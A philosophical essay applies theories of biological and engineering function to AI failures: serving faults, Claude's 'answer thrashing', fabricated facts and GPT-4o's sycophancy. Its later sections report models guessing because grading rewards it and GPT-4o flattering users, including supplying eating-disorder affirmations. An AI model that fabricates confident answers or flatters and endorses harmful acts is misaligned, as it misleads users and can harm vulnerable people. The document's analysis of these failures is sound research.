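Neither Boorse nor Wakefield wrote about servers, but their theories give much the same verdict on the faults of 2024 and 2025. For Boorse, the running copies of one model now make a usable reference class, because a serving fault makes some copies worse than others. Suppose that sound copies work with efficiency *h*, faulty ones with efficiency *f*, and a share *p* of the copies is faulty. The class average is then

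*m* = (1 − *p*)*h* + *pf*

and a faulty copy falls short of it by *m* − *f* = (1 − *p*)(*h* − *f*). If 16 percent of the copies are faulty, the shortfall is 84 percent of the full gap between a sound copy and a faulty one. That would count as a dysfunction under any reasonable cut-off. Boorse's theory also needs a goal, but it hardly matters which one we choose, since stray characters serve neither accuracy, nor the user, nor Anthropic's income.

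Under the formula, the shortfall disappears as *p* approaches 1, so a fault on every server would seem not to count as a fault. Comparing the system with its own performance a month earlier avoids this problem, and that comparison is easy to defend if the system's weights have not changed.

On Wakefield's account of function, the garbled output is also a malfunction, if we extend the account from evolution to engineering. The program that picks tokens is there because it turns the model's probabilities into sensible text. When it picks tokens to which the model gave low probability, it fails to do the thing that explains why it is there. That does not make it a disorder, since the obvious harm fell on customers. The output also fits Baker's definition, since competent users asked ordinary questions and got worse answers than the system was supposed to give. It cannot be a design feature of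 the training, as the goblins were, because no reward is needed to explain it. Floridi and his colleagues deny that software can fail at its function and would blame the people who wrote the compiler, but they could still call a misconfigured server a defective specimen of its type.

All these verdicts treat the chatbot as the whole running system. Someone who identified it with the weights alone could say that an intact model had been placed in bad surroundings, which is a mismatch. In the routing error, the router failed at its function by sending requests to the wrong servers. The mismatch reading still has some appeal there, because the servers that received the misrouted requests may have been working as configured.

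In Claude Code, deleting the record of reasoning at every turn was a dysfunction, because the software was built to delete it only once. The lower reasoning setting worked as intended, and in calling it "the wrong tradeoff" Anthropic conceded a bad decision rather than a defect. The word limit is close to what Floridi and his colleagues call a misfunction, because it was meant to shorten answers and had an avoidable side effect on the code.

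### Repair by going back

A serving fault leaves the model's weights unchanged, so engineers can compare the faulty system with an undamaged copy, which doctors can almost never do with a patient. They can send the same request to the same weights on a suspect server and on one known to work, then compare the probabilities each computes before a token is chosen at random. A difference too large to come from rounding means that the calculation has gone wrong. If the probabilities match but the suspect server still picks improbable tokens more often over many trials, the fault is in how it selects tokens. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip and requires equivalent results from all of them. Philipp Schmid, an engineer at Google DeepMind, wondered whether this flexibility was worth the trouble it causes. Using several kinds of chip certainly creates more places for faults to arise, but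 it also lets engineers check each kind against the other two.

Engineers can then repair the system by restoring a state that worked, or by correcting the one step that differs from it. They don't have to retrain the model or understand how its weights produce its answers. With Claude Code, engineers found the harmful instruction by removing lines from the standing instructions and measuring the effect of each removal.

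However, restoring an earlier state can succeed without showing that anything was broken. Anthropic reversed the reasoning setting as it might have reversed a bug, and users were satisfied in either case. A known good state is one that somebody preferred, and restoring it removes a bad decision as effectively as a dysfunction. Distinguishing the two requires asking whether the changed part was doing what it was there to do.

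### Answer thrashing

Some garbled output comes from the weights themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company released only to selected partners in April 2026, describes a behaviour called "answer thrashing". While reasoning through a task, the model indicates that it is about to write a certain word or number and then writes a different one. It remarks on the mistake, tries again and repeats it, and its language often becomes angrier with each attempt. It usually recovers, but occasionally it submits an empty answer.

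Anthropic estimates that this happened in about one in 10,000 training transcripts and expects it to happen rarely, if at all, in ordinary use. The rate was about 70 percent lower than in training an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, which implies a rate of very roughly one in 3,000 for that model.

In the clearest example, Opus 4.6 correctly worked out that the area of a triangle was 24 square centimetres but kept giving the answer as 48. It wrote that it had typed 48 again, suggested that a demon had possessed it, derived 24 once more, and submitted 48. Anthropic found that the answer key used in training was wrong. The model had received a higher reward for answering 48, so it had apparently memorised that answer, though it could still work out the correct one.

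Two examinations of the model's internal states supported this explanation. Researchers traced the answer back through the network to a "say 48" feature, a pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to write 48. The feature was already active in the problem statement, before the model had calculated anything. A second tool, which translates internal states into words, produced "the standard answer is 48" from the same part of the text. This is good evidence about one transcript, but other cases may have different causes.

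Anthropic revises this explanation in its account of Mythos Preview, where it reports thrashing in varied situations, including over variable names in computer code. Variable names have no answer key, so a wrong key cannot explain every case. The company now suggests that memorised sequences of any kind, not just answers, can interfere. That fits the wider range of cases, though the evidence for it is less direct than the trace of the number 48.

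### Two habits in conflict

Under the revised explanation, the "say 48" feature in the triangle problem did what the reward had shaped it to do, so it was a design feature in the same sense as the goblins. On the selected-function account, training presumably kept the feature because writing 48 raised the score. Training also kept whatever the model uses to do arithmetic, because correct arithmetic raises the score on most problems. Both parts were therefore performing their selected functions, but they interfered with each other.

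Whether thrashing is a dysfunction depends on what normally makes the final answer follow from the working. If training built a mechanism that carries the result of a calculation into the answer, and kept it because it did so, then that mechanism failed here and thrashing is a dysfunction. If there is no such mechanism, and a memorised answer and a calculated one simply compete until the stronger wins, then nothing has failed, and thrashing is what one should expect from training on a wrong answer.

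People have a milder version of the problem. Someone who has just changed a password may type the old one for days out of habit, and no doctor would diagnose a disorder. If she said the new password aloud, typed the old one, noticed, and repeated this twenty times in a row, a neurologist might want to examine her. The habit would be no more faulty than before, but she would seem to have lost the ability to override it. Thrashing similarly looks like a dysfunction because the error keeps recurring after it has been identified.

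The variable names suggest a mismatch instead. The model may be reproducing a memorised run of code that was useful in the programs where it occurred, but the current program needs a different name. In that case its memory is intact, though this doesn't explain why it fails to correct the name after detecting the error.

Boorse's theory gives limited support for calling thrashing a malfunction, even though thrashing is rare. His statistics compare the members of a class, not the occasions in one member's life. A person who stumbles over a word once in 10,000 sentences, for example, does not have a speech disorder. All copies of Mythos Preview share the tendency to thrash, and the model compares well with Opus 4.6.

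Engineers could learn more by suppressing the "say 48" feature and running the triangle problem again. If the model then answered 24, that would show it can give the answer it worked out when the memorised one doesn't interfere, and the remaining question would be why the memorised answer overrode it. If the model still could not write 24, something other than that feature would be preventing it.

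Even with a firm diagnosis, the model would be harder to repair than the servers were. Engineers can check the answer against the correct area of the triangle, but that does not give them a working copy of the mechanism that should have produced it. Restoring weights saved before the model memorised 48 would also remove everything useful it learned afterwards. Engineers can correct the answer key or remove repeated sequences from the data, but they then have to train the model further, or wait for the next one, to find out whether the change worked. The 70 percent drop is between two different models, so it cannot be attributed to any particular repair.

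Reports on later models have not settled the matter. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Mythos 5 covers the broader category of frustration and prolonged uncertainty during training. Anthropic fixes training faults when it finds that they cause such behaviour, but it remained unsure of the root cause. Its *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 attributed only about 1 percent of expressed distress in training to broken or impossible tasks, and the rest to tasks that were hard or hard to verify. Of the models measured, Mythos 5.1 also had the lowest rate of episodes in which a model committed to an answer and then changed it at least ten times. These episodes include genuine indecision about difficult problems, so the rate may be lower because the model is better at solving them, even if memorised answers interfere as often as before.

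## Fabricated facts

A fabrication, usually called a hallucination, is a confident false statement. It is harder to spot in a transcript than garbled text or answer thrashing because it reads just like a true statement. In May 2025, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, a member of their team, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain such answers without supposing that anything is broken. They argue that ordinary training produces models that guess and that ordinary tests reward guessing.

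### Facts with no pattern behind them

The explanation starts with pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text. Kalai and colleagues show that errors would arise even if the training text contained no false statements. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that a model can learn from examples and apply to new sentences, but birthdays follow no pattern. A model that has learned from thousands of obituaries that a date of birth comes after the name will supply a date even for someone whose birthday it never saw. With 365 dates to choose from, it will nearly always be wrong.

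Their proof compares writing statements with sorting them. Take a pile in which half the statements come from the training text and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. Use the model to sort the pile, accepting a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of plausible falsehoods. Let *s* be the share of the pile that it sorts wrongly, *V* the number of valid statements, and *r* the rate at which the model writes falsehoods of its own. Then

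*r* ≥ 2*s* − *V*/*E* − *δ*

For birthdays *V*/*E* is small, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, *δ*, measures the model's miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the frequency of those statements in text like the training text. If the gap were large, scaling the probabilities up or down would reduce the loss, so pretraining tends to close it. A model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones sorts them no better than chance, so *s* is about one half and *r* is close to one.

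*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, uses a method from Alan Turing to estimate how many such facts there are. If many items in a sample appear exactly once, many others are probably missing from it. The share of facts that the training text states only once is therefore a rough minimum for the rate of fabrication. If 20 percent of birthday facts appear only once, a base model (one that has only been pretrained) should fabricate on at least 20 percent of them. The 2025 paper extends this result to questions and to training text that contains "I don't know". It also shows that a calibrated model can come close to this minimum in the same idealised setting.

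A base model that invents a birthday is therefore doing what training shaped it to do, which makes the invention a design feature. Other false statements have other causes. In ten separate trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered "two" or "three" when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", probably in part because it receives words as tokens rather than letters. A related model that reasons step by step spelled the word out and counted correctly. Some errors repeat errors in the training text. Others arise because a question is unlike anything in that text, and these would be cases of mismatch.

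### Tests that reward a guess

Developers try to remove fabrications in the later stages of training, with partial success. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests developers use to judge the result. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 30 percent sure of an answer can therefore expect 0.3 points from guessing and none from abstaining. Guessing has the higher expected score at any confidence above zero, so a model that never abstains will outscore an otherwise identical one that says "I don't know" when unsure. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use this scoring, and the tenth may give "I don't know" a lower score than an answer containing fabrications.

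They propose to state a confidence threshold *t* in each question and to deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A model with confidence *p* can then expect *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) from guessing, which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. For the model that is 30 percent sure, the sums come out like this:

| Stated threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score from guessing | Better choice |
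|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | guess |
| 25% | 1/3 | 0.07 | guess |
| 50% | 1 | −0.40 | abstain |
| 75% | 3 | −1.80 | abstain |
| 90% | 9 | −6.00 | abstain |

A later version of the work, published in Nature as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The o4-mini model answered almost every question and got more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made many fewer errors, but the less reliable o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy, the usual measure.

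If developers keep the versions that score best, guessing persists because it raises the score, which is the kind of explanation a selected function requires. The argument is good evidence that the incentive exists but weaker evidence about how much fabrication it causes, since nobody has trained two otherwise identical frontier models under the two scoring rules and compared them.

### Whether fabrication is inevitable

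On Baker's definition, an artefact malfunctions only if what it fails to do is physically possible. A proof that no model could avoid fabrication would therefore count against calling fabrication a malfunction. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) offer such a proof in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They imagine a world in which every question has exactly one correct answer, and they say a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it still gets some question wrong.

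The proof takes any set of models that a computer program could list, counting each stage of training as a separate model, and numbers all the models and all the questions. It then defines the correct answer to question 1 to be different from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 to be different from model 2's, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong about at least one question. A variant of the construction makes every model wrong about infinitely many.

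In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept this theorem and prove a slightly stronger one, but they deny that it explains any practical failure. An infinite set of questions can have a tiny probability of coming up, as with questions longer than a million words. They prove that with enough good training data, a suitable algorithm and some knowledge of how long questions tend to be, developers can make the probability of hallucination as small as they like. They conclude that when fabrication is a practical problem, the data or the algorithm is at fault. The two theorems are compatible because the first concerns the number of wrong answers and the second concerns their probability. Neither theorem helps with facts that no available text records, such as some people's birthdays.

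A model can still abstain on those questions. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers a fixed list of questions, does calculations, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never fabricates, so they hold that fabrication is inevitable only for base models. Xu and colleagues would still count its abstentions as hallucinations, because "I don't know" is not the one correct answer. Much of this dispute is therefore about how to define hallucination. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says that accuracy will never reach 100 percent, because some questions have no available answer, but that fabrication is avoidable.

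Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, disagree for a reason unrelated to computability. They argue that the transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots, has to keep adding words that cohere with the words before, and has no way to decline. In their view, checks added afterwards can hide the resulting fabrications but never cure them. Coherence doesn't guarantee truth, but "I don't know" is also a coherent string of words, and a transformer can learn when to write it.

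### A signal of familiarity

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how internal features of Claude 3.5 Haiku influence one another and found part of the mechanism by which the model declines to answer. Without chat formatting, the model completed a sentence about the sport played by Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, with "pickleball". In a chat, it apologised and said that it could find no record of him. The researchers identified a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default in any chat and that an unfamiliar name strengthens further. For Michael Jordan, features that respond to known people and known answers suppress this group, and the model replies "basketball".

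They then directly strengthened the known-answer features during the question about Batkin, and the model named a sport apparently at random. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a forum post about a small Google model, reports a similar effect. Boosting features specific to Jordan during a question about Batkin raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4 to 12.5 percent and made it the most likely answer.

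The same mechanism also seems to explain a fabrication that nobody induced. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. The known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and when the researchers suppressed them far enough, Claude declined to answer. Claude had apparently recognised Karpathy's name without knowing his papers. This account is incomplete. The researchers had to push features well beyond their usual strength to get clear effects, and activating the unknown-name features did not make Claude refuse the question about Jordan.

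The known-answer features could have failed inside a system that otherwise works as trained. Whether they did depends on why training kept them, as with the chatbot that refused to "kill" a process. If training kept them because they mark questions the model can answer, they failed by giving a false signal about Karpathy. But if it kept them because they respond to familiar names, which usually go with known answers, they worked properly.

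Even a false signal is not necessarily a dysfunction. A smoke alarm that goes off over burnt toast is not broken, since any detector working from imperfect evidence makes some errors, and its threshold determines which kind it makes more often. When answers are graded only as right or wrong, a wrong answer scores no worse than a refusal, while a needless refusal loses a possible point. The best threshold for answering is then very low, so familiarity signals that fire on weak evidence may be set where the grading favors. This incentive may explain why the circuit does so little to stop guesses.

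Damage done by later training would point to a dysfunction, but poorer calibration is not proof of such damage. In an OpenAI comparison that Kalai and colleagues reproduce, GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its rate of right answers well after pretraining and less well after reinforcement learning. On their theory, however, a model has to lose calibration, in the sense of *δ*, to stop fabricating, because it must say "I don't know" more often than the training text would lead it to. A better test would follow the known-answer features through saved stages of training and check at each stage how well they predict whether the model's answers are right.

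### When everyone has the condition

Boorse's theory faces the same difficulty here as it did with identical copies, but on a larger scale, because all language models fabricate to some extent. Kraemer (2013), in *Statistical theories of functions and the problem of epidemic disease*, notes that critics have often called this kind of problem insurmountable. The standard example is tooth decay, which dentists regard as a disease even though it is statistically normal in a population where nearly every adult has it.

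Boorse's clause on environmental agents was meant for such cases, since bacteria attack a tooth from outside. *The dental anomaly* reports that he later decided tooth decay and lung irritation were too few examples to justify a two-part definition, and accepted that tooth decay is normal. It objects that only just over a third of adults in the United Kingdom had obvious decay in the latest survey. If so, sound teeth are typical there again, and the clause may not be needed to classify tooth decay as abnormal.

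For the clause to apply to chatbots, an outside agent must limit an ability. Right-or-wrong grading might qualify, since it comes from outside the model and discourages abstention. But a base model fabricates before anyone has graded its answers, so the tendency doesn't begin with grading the way decay in a healthy tooth begins with bacteria. It is more like a universal genetic disease, which Boorse says cannot exist. At most, the clause covers the fabrication that grading adds or preserves.

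Another reply is to choose the reference class more carefully. *Defining mental disorder. Exploring the 'natural function' approach* points out that a damaged liver would look normal in a class of heavy-drinking men. A fault could likewise look normal among chatbots selected on the same benchmarks. The remedy would be to include models selected under other rules, if there were enough of them.

Hallucination rates differ a good deal between models. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, the rate is the share of questions a model failed to get right where it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. According to the website Live in the Future, the rates in spring 2026 were 86 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 50 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 got 57 percent of all questions right, so it gave false answers to about 37 percent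 of the full set. Newer models have since replaced all three.

With differences this large, a model that fabricates much more than its rivals can at least count as malfunctioning under Boorse's theory, provided they belong in one class. The amount of fabrication they all share would not count as a malfunction. Some philosophers conclude that how common a condition is has no bearing on whether it is pathological, but they then need another way to decide how much fabrication is too much.

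### Confabulation in patients

In psychiatry, a confabulation is a false memory that fills a gap, without any intention to deceive. It is most common in severe memory disorders such as dementia and Korsakoff's syndrome. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, proposed the term as a more exact metaphor than "hallucination" for a chatbot's fabricated facts. A hallucination is a false perception, and a chatbot answering a question perceives nothing. In *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) work out the comparison in detail. They keep "hallucination" for speech-recognition software, which sometimes transcribes words that nobody spoke.

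Patients and chatbots both fill gaps with plausible material, and leading questions make both more likely to do it. But de Boer and colleagues stress that the behaviour is similar while the mechanisms differ fundamentally. In people, confabulation reflects a breakdown in functions such as tracking where a memory came from, putting events in order and monitoring what one is about to say. In one theory, this monitoring works like an editor who checks each retrieved memory against earlier ones and the task at hand. De Boer and colleagues write that chatbots have no such executive control and only rudimentary self-monitoring.

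A patient with Korsakoff's syndrome has lost something that people typically have and that selection presumably favoured, so Boorse and Wakefield would agree that he has a dysfunction. A chatbot can't have lost an editor it never had, but the "can't answer" features do a little of an editor's work. When they wrongly switch off, the chatbot is more like the patient than de Boer and her colleagues allow.

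An example from de Boer and her colleagues also shows that a false answer alone is weak evidence of a disorder. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, healthy people and chatbots alike may answer "two", although it was Noah's Ark. No doctor would diagnose a memory disorder from that answer. De Boer's team also doesn't count it as confabulation when a chatbot repeats an error from its training data, because the chatbot is then just misinformed.

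### Treatment

If guessing is a design feature, developers should change the scoring. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* reports an experiment on whether this change would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard, in which a model answers each question twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The experiment used four models and the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores.

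| Model | Right | Right with the check | Wrong | Wrong with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from Claude, but it also removed some right answers from every model, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in each question, a version of the check raised every model's score, whatever the penalty. This is good evidence that the new scoring would favour safeguards. The researchers didn't retrain the models, so the experiment doesn't show whether models developed under such scoring would fabricate less.

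It also suggests that incentives are only part of the problem. The models abstained more when the stated threshold rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by answering nothing. Even with the rule stated, they guessed too often. Either their tendency to answer is too strong for an instruction to override, or their internal signals of certainty are poor.

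If the signals are at fault, the remedy is to repair them, but there is little evidence that this works. Suppressing the known-answer features stopped the fabrication about Karpathy, but that was one question to one model, and leaving them suppressed might make the model refuse questions it can answer. The comparison with psychiatry suggests an outside check instead. Therapists teach patients to ask whether other people perceive the same thing, and de Boer and colleagues liken this to having several models criticise one another's answers. The consistency check is a simpler version that compares answers from the same model. We can infer little about the cause from its success, because comparing answers can catch a bad guess whether it came from a faulty signal or from the scoring.

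A chatbot that lacks a fact can search for it, and Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which search reduced fabrication. Search does not help with counting letters, though, and when it finds nothing, right-or-wrong grading still favors guessing over admitting ignorance.

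## Flattery in GPT-4o

Ratings from users can reward a chatbot for agreeing with them. Researchers call the result sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users, agree with them too readily or approve of whatever they have done. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, conspicuously sycophantic. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a test, first reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT supplied them, including one about how hunger "forges me anew". OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what had happened.

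### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains ChatGPT on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also changed the use of memory and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably made things worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

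Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' thumbs give them 0.4 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal carries a share *w* of the total weight, the scores are

frank: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.4*w* = 0.8 − 0.4*w*

flattering: 0.5(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.5 + 0.4*w*

The frank answer scores higher as long as *w* is below 0.375. Above that, training reinforces flattery, even though the primary signal still rates the frank answer higher by the same margin.

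OpenAI's checks before the launch gave mixed results. Its offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared sets of questions, generally looked good. Users also seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares the results. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI's launch process had no evaluation for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk and its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, discourages flattery. The company launched the update because users had liked it, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

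The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the shorter and earlier account, attributes the flattery to too much attention to short-term feedback. It says the company designed ChatGPT's default personality to be useful, supportive and respectful, and concedes that such qualities can have unintended side effects.

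The programmer Simon Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's longer account to a good postmortem of an outage, except that the incident was "an AI personality bug". But Anthropic's postmortem of its garbled output identified servers and a compiler that were not working as intended, whereas OpenAI's describes a model that learned the behavior it was rewarded for. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It did not report retraining the model with each change left out, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

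### How much chatbots flatter

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models from seven developers, including GPT-4o. They measured how often a model endorsed something the user had done or was thinking of doing:

- On 3,027 general requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's action 48 percent more often than people did.
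- On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and where the community had voted that the writer had, the models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time.
- On 6,560 statements about harmful acts, including deception and forgery, they endorsed the act 47 percent of the time.

The Decoder gives an example from the study in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular reply on Reddit explained that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable" and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

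People endorsed none of the Reddit posts only because the researchers had picked posts that the community condemned. The rates for advice and harmful acts leave out answers that took no explicit side, so for the typical model they cover only 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice. Even so, siding with the writer in half of the condemned cases is a lot, and the habit clearly wasn't limited to OpenAI's models. The models tested are older than those now on sale, so the figures do not measure current ones.

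Cheng and her colleagues also ran three experiments on 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined having behaved badly in a dispute and read either a flattering reply or a critical one. In the third, 800 participants talked to a chatbot about a conflict from their own lives. The flattered participants were 62 and 43 percent surer they were in the right in the imagined disputes, and 25 percent surer in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by 28, 21 and 10 percent in the same order. They still rated the flattering replies as better, trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again.

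The smaller effects, from real conflicts, are the better guide to ordinary use, though they concern what people said they would do after one conversation. The preference for flattery matters more for explaining GPT-4o. OpenAI's A/B test compared whole versions of a model, so users might have liked the new one for reasons other than flattery. Cheng's team varied the flattery itself and found that people liked it.

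### Madness as dysfunction and as strategy

Psychiatrists have to explain traits that cause trouble but also seem to help the person who has them. In his 2022 book *Madness: A Philosophical Exploration*, Justin Garson, a philosopher at Hunter College in New York, contrasted two views of such traits. In the first, which he calls madness-as-dysfunction, people are mad because something inside them is not working as it should. In the second, madness-as-strategy, everything inside them is working properly and the madness may have a purpose, although the person need not be aware of it. He uses "madness" broadly, to include depression and panic attacks.

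The contrast between dysfunction and strategy differs from the familiar one between biological and psychological explanations. As Garson (2024) explains in *Madness-as-strategy as an alternative to psychiatry’s dysfunction-centered model*, a therapist who blames panic on a self-perpetuating pattern of thoughts is also describing a dysfunction. He finds both views throughout history. The French physician Philippe Pinel compared some psychotic episodes to fever, the body's way of fighting infection, and thought they should usually run their course. The first edition of the American diagnostic manual, published in 1952, defined its main classes of non-organic disorder as ways of coping with stress. Under the third edition, published in 1980, every mental disorder involves a dysfunction.

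The two views suggest different treatments. If depression is a chemical imbalance, a doctor should correct the chemistry. If it is an evolved signal that something in a person's life is going wrong, as Garson thinks it often is, the doctor should find out what is going wrong. Many people with a diagnosis of borderline personality disorder have a history of abuse or neglect, and their mistrust of others may once have protected them. A therapist could then ask whether the mistrust still protects them. Garson doesn't think all madness is like this. He accepts that the confusion of Lewy body dementia comes from misfolded proteins in the brain. In *Précis of Madness*, Garson (2025) even endorses Wakefield's definition of a disorder as a harmful dysfunction, but suspects that many conditions we now call disorders don't meet it.

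The *Précis* opened a symposium on the book. In another contribution, *Reconceptualizing Delusion*, Palafox-Harris and Sullivan Bissett (2025) objected that a strategy need not be an adaptation. They discuss the Capgras delusion, in which a patient believes that an impostor has replaced someone close to him. Brain damage may have dulled his emotional response to his wife's face, and the belief that she is an impostor makes sense of the missing feeling. They agree that this could be a strategy, but think a better one would be to conclude that he is ill. In their view, the delusion depends on faulty reasoning, perhaps only of the kind everyone has, so his belief-forming mechanisms are not doing perfectly what they evolved to do. They think it matters more whether a delusion involves everyday or abnormal dysfunction.

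Garson (2025) replies in *Madness Revisited* that reasoning can fall short of an ideal without failing at its evolved function. Our appetite for sugar, for example, works as it evolved to, but it harms us now that sweet food is abundant. He adds that some failures may themselves be designed. Freud thought that memory lapses, such as forgetting a former lover's name, help people manage anxiety or grief.

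Núñez de Prado Gordillo (2025), in *Into the Deep End*, objects that both views measure madness against a fixed standard of a well-functioning mind. Some madness may be a real breakdown caused by a person's circumstances, and he does not think that would make it less valuable. Garson replies that he needs only a minimal notion of normality, on which a part is normal if it performs its function, whether or not the result is good. Teenage pregnancy, for example, is normal reproductive function, but a society may still want to discourage it.

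In *Madness by Design*, Khalidi (2025) argues that if some madness is by design and some is dysfunction, nothing unites the category. Garson welcomes this conclusion and would be content to see psychiatry replaced by separate practices, including psychotherapy, neurology and peer support. Khalidi also draws on Frantz Fanon, a psychiatrist in colonial Algeria, to argue that the pathology sometimes lies in a political regime rather than in the people who suffer under it.

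Tekin (2023), in a review of *Madness*, criticizes Garson for never specifying what madness is a strategy for. She also notes that many people combine both views, taking medication for anxiety without seeing it as merely a fault in the brain. Sofia Jeppsson and Paul Lodge, writing about their own madness in the European Journal of Analytic Philosophy's *Book symposium on Justin Garson’s Madness* (2025), stress that madness can serve a purpose for people while harming them.

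### A trait that training selected

GPT-4o is in some ways an easier case for Garson's contrast than depression is, though none of these philosophers was writing about chatbots. Tekin's question has a plain answer, since flattery was a way to get a high score. Palafox-Harris and Sullivan Bissett are right that a benefit alone does not show that a trait was selected for, but their objection is also easier to meet here. Any selection for delusions took place in the distant past and has to be inferred, whereas OpenAI built GPT-4o's reward and can describe it.

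If OpenAI's explanation is right, the internal states that produce flattery exist because flattery raised the score, so they were performing the function they were selected for. The A/B test was a second round of selection, in which the company chose to release a version that users liked. On this account, nothing in the model had failed, and the flattery was a design feature.

As with the chatbot that refused to "kill" a process, a dysfunction would be more plausible if later training had damaged an ability the model once had. The primary reward signal had limited sycophancy, so earlier training may have built a mechanism for disagreeing with users. OpenAI could look for damage to that mechanism by comparing the model's internal states before and after the later training.

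By Baker's definition, however, which depends on the designers' intentions, GPT-4o was malfunctioning. OpenAI wanted a model that was supportive without being sycophantic, and competent users who asked ordinary questions did not get one. The selected function still explains why the flattery appeared, and predicts that training on the same rewards would produce it again, but OpenAI had reason to remove it because it had intended something else. The company did not have to regard the model as broken in order to withdraw it, since a trait can be both functional and unwelcome, as in Garson's example of teenage pregnancy.

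### Whether the training process failed

A critic could reply that the flattery was still a defect. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings because they were supposed to track helpfulness, and a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in the people who evaluate them, so that answers look better without being better. If the reward stopped tracking helpfulness, the training process failed. Its product would then be defective even if it did what the reward encouraged, just as a crankshaft from a faulty mould is defective even if it matches the mould exactly.

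Fagerberg and Garson's *Proper Functions are Proximal Functions* offers a way to locate the failure by arguing that a part's function is only its most immediate effect. The heart's function is to pump, and circulating the blood is the function of the whole circulatory system. If blocked fallopian tubes make an animal infertile, her ovaries are not dysfunctional, even though they can no longer contribute to a pregnancy. Similarly, when a car won't go, every part of the engine is failing to make it go, but a mechanic needs to replace only some of them.

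For GPT-4o, this means checking each part of the training in turn. The feedback buttons recorded what users liked. The algorithm made high-scoring answers more frequent, and the model produced them. The part most likely to have failed is the weighting of the signals, because its immediate job was to rank answers in the order OpenAI wanted and it apparently ranked flattery too high. OpenAI's review also failed, because its evaluations did not cover flattery and the company trusted the A/B test over some testers who sensed a problem.

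The critic is therefore right that the training process failed, but this does not show that the model has a dysfunction. The crankshaft is defective because it departs from the shape engineers specified before it was cast. A trained model has no such specification, as Buda, Manganini and Primiero argued, and on the selected-function account its parts get their functions from training. A critic who appeals to what OpenAI wanted returns to Baker's standard. Khalidi likewise argues that in colonial Algeria the fault lay in the system and the individual's response to it was normal.

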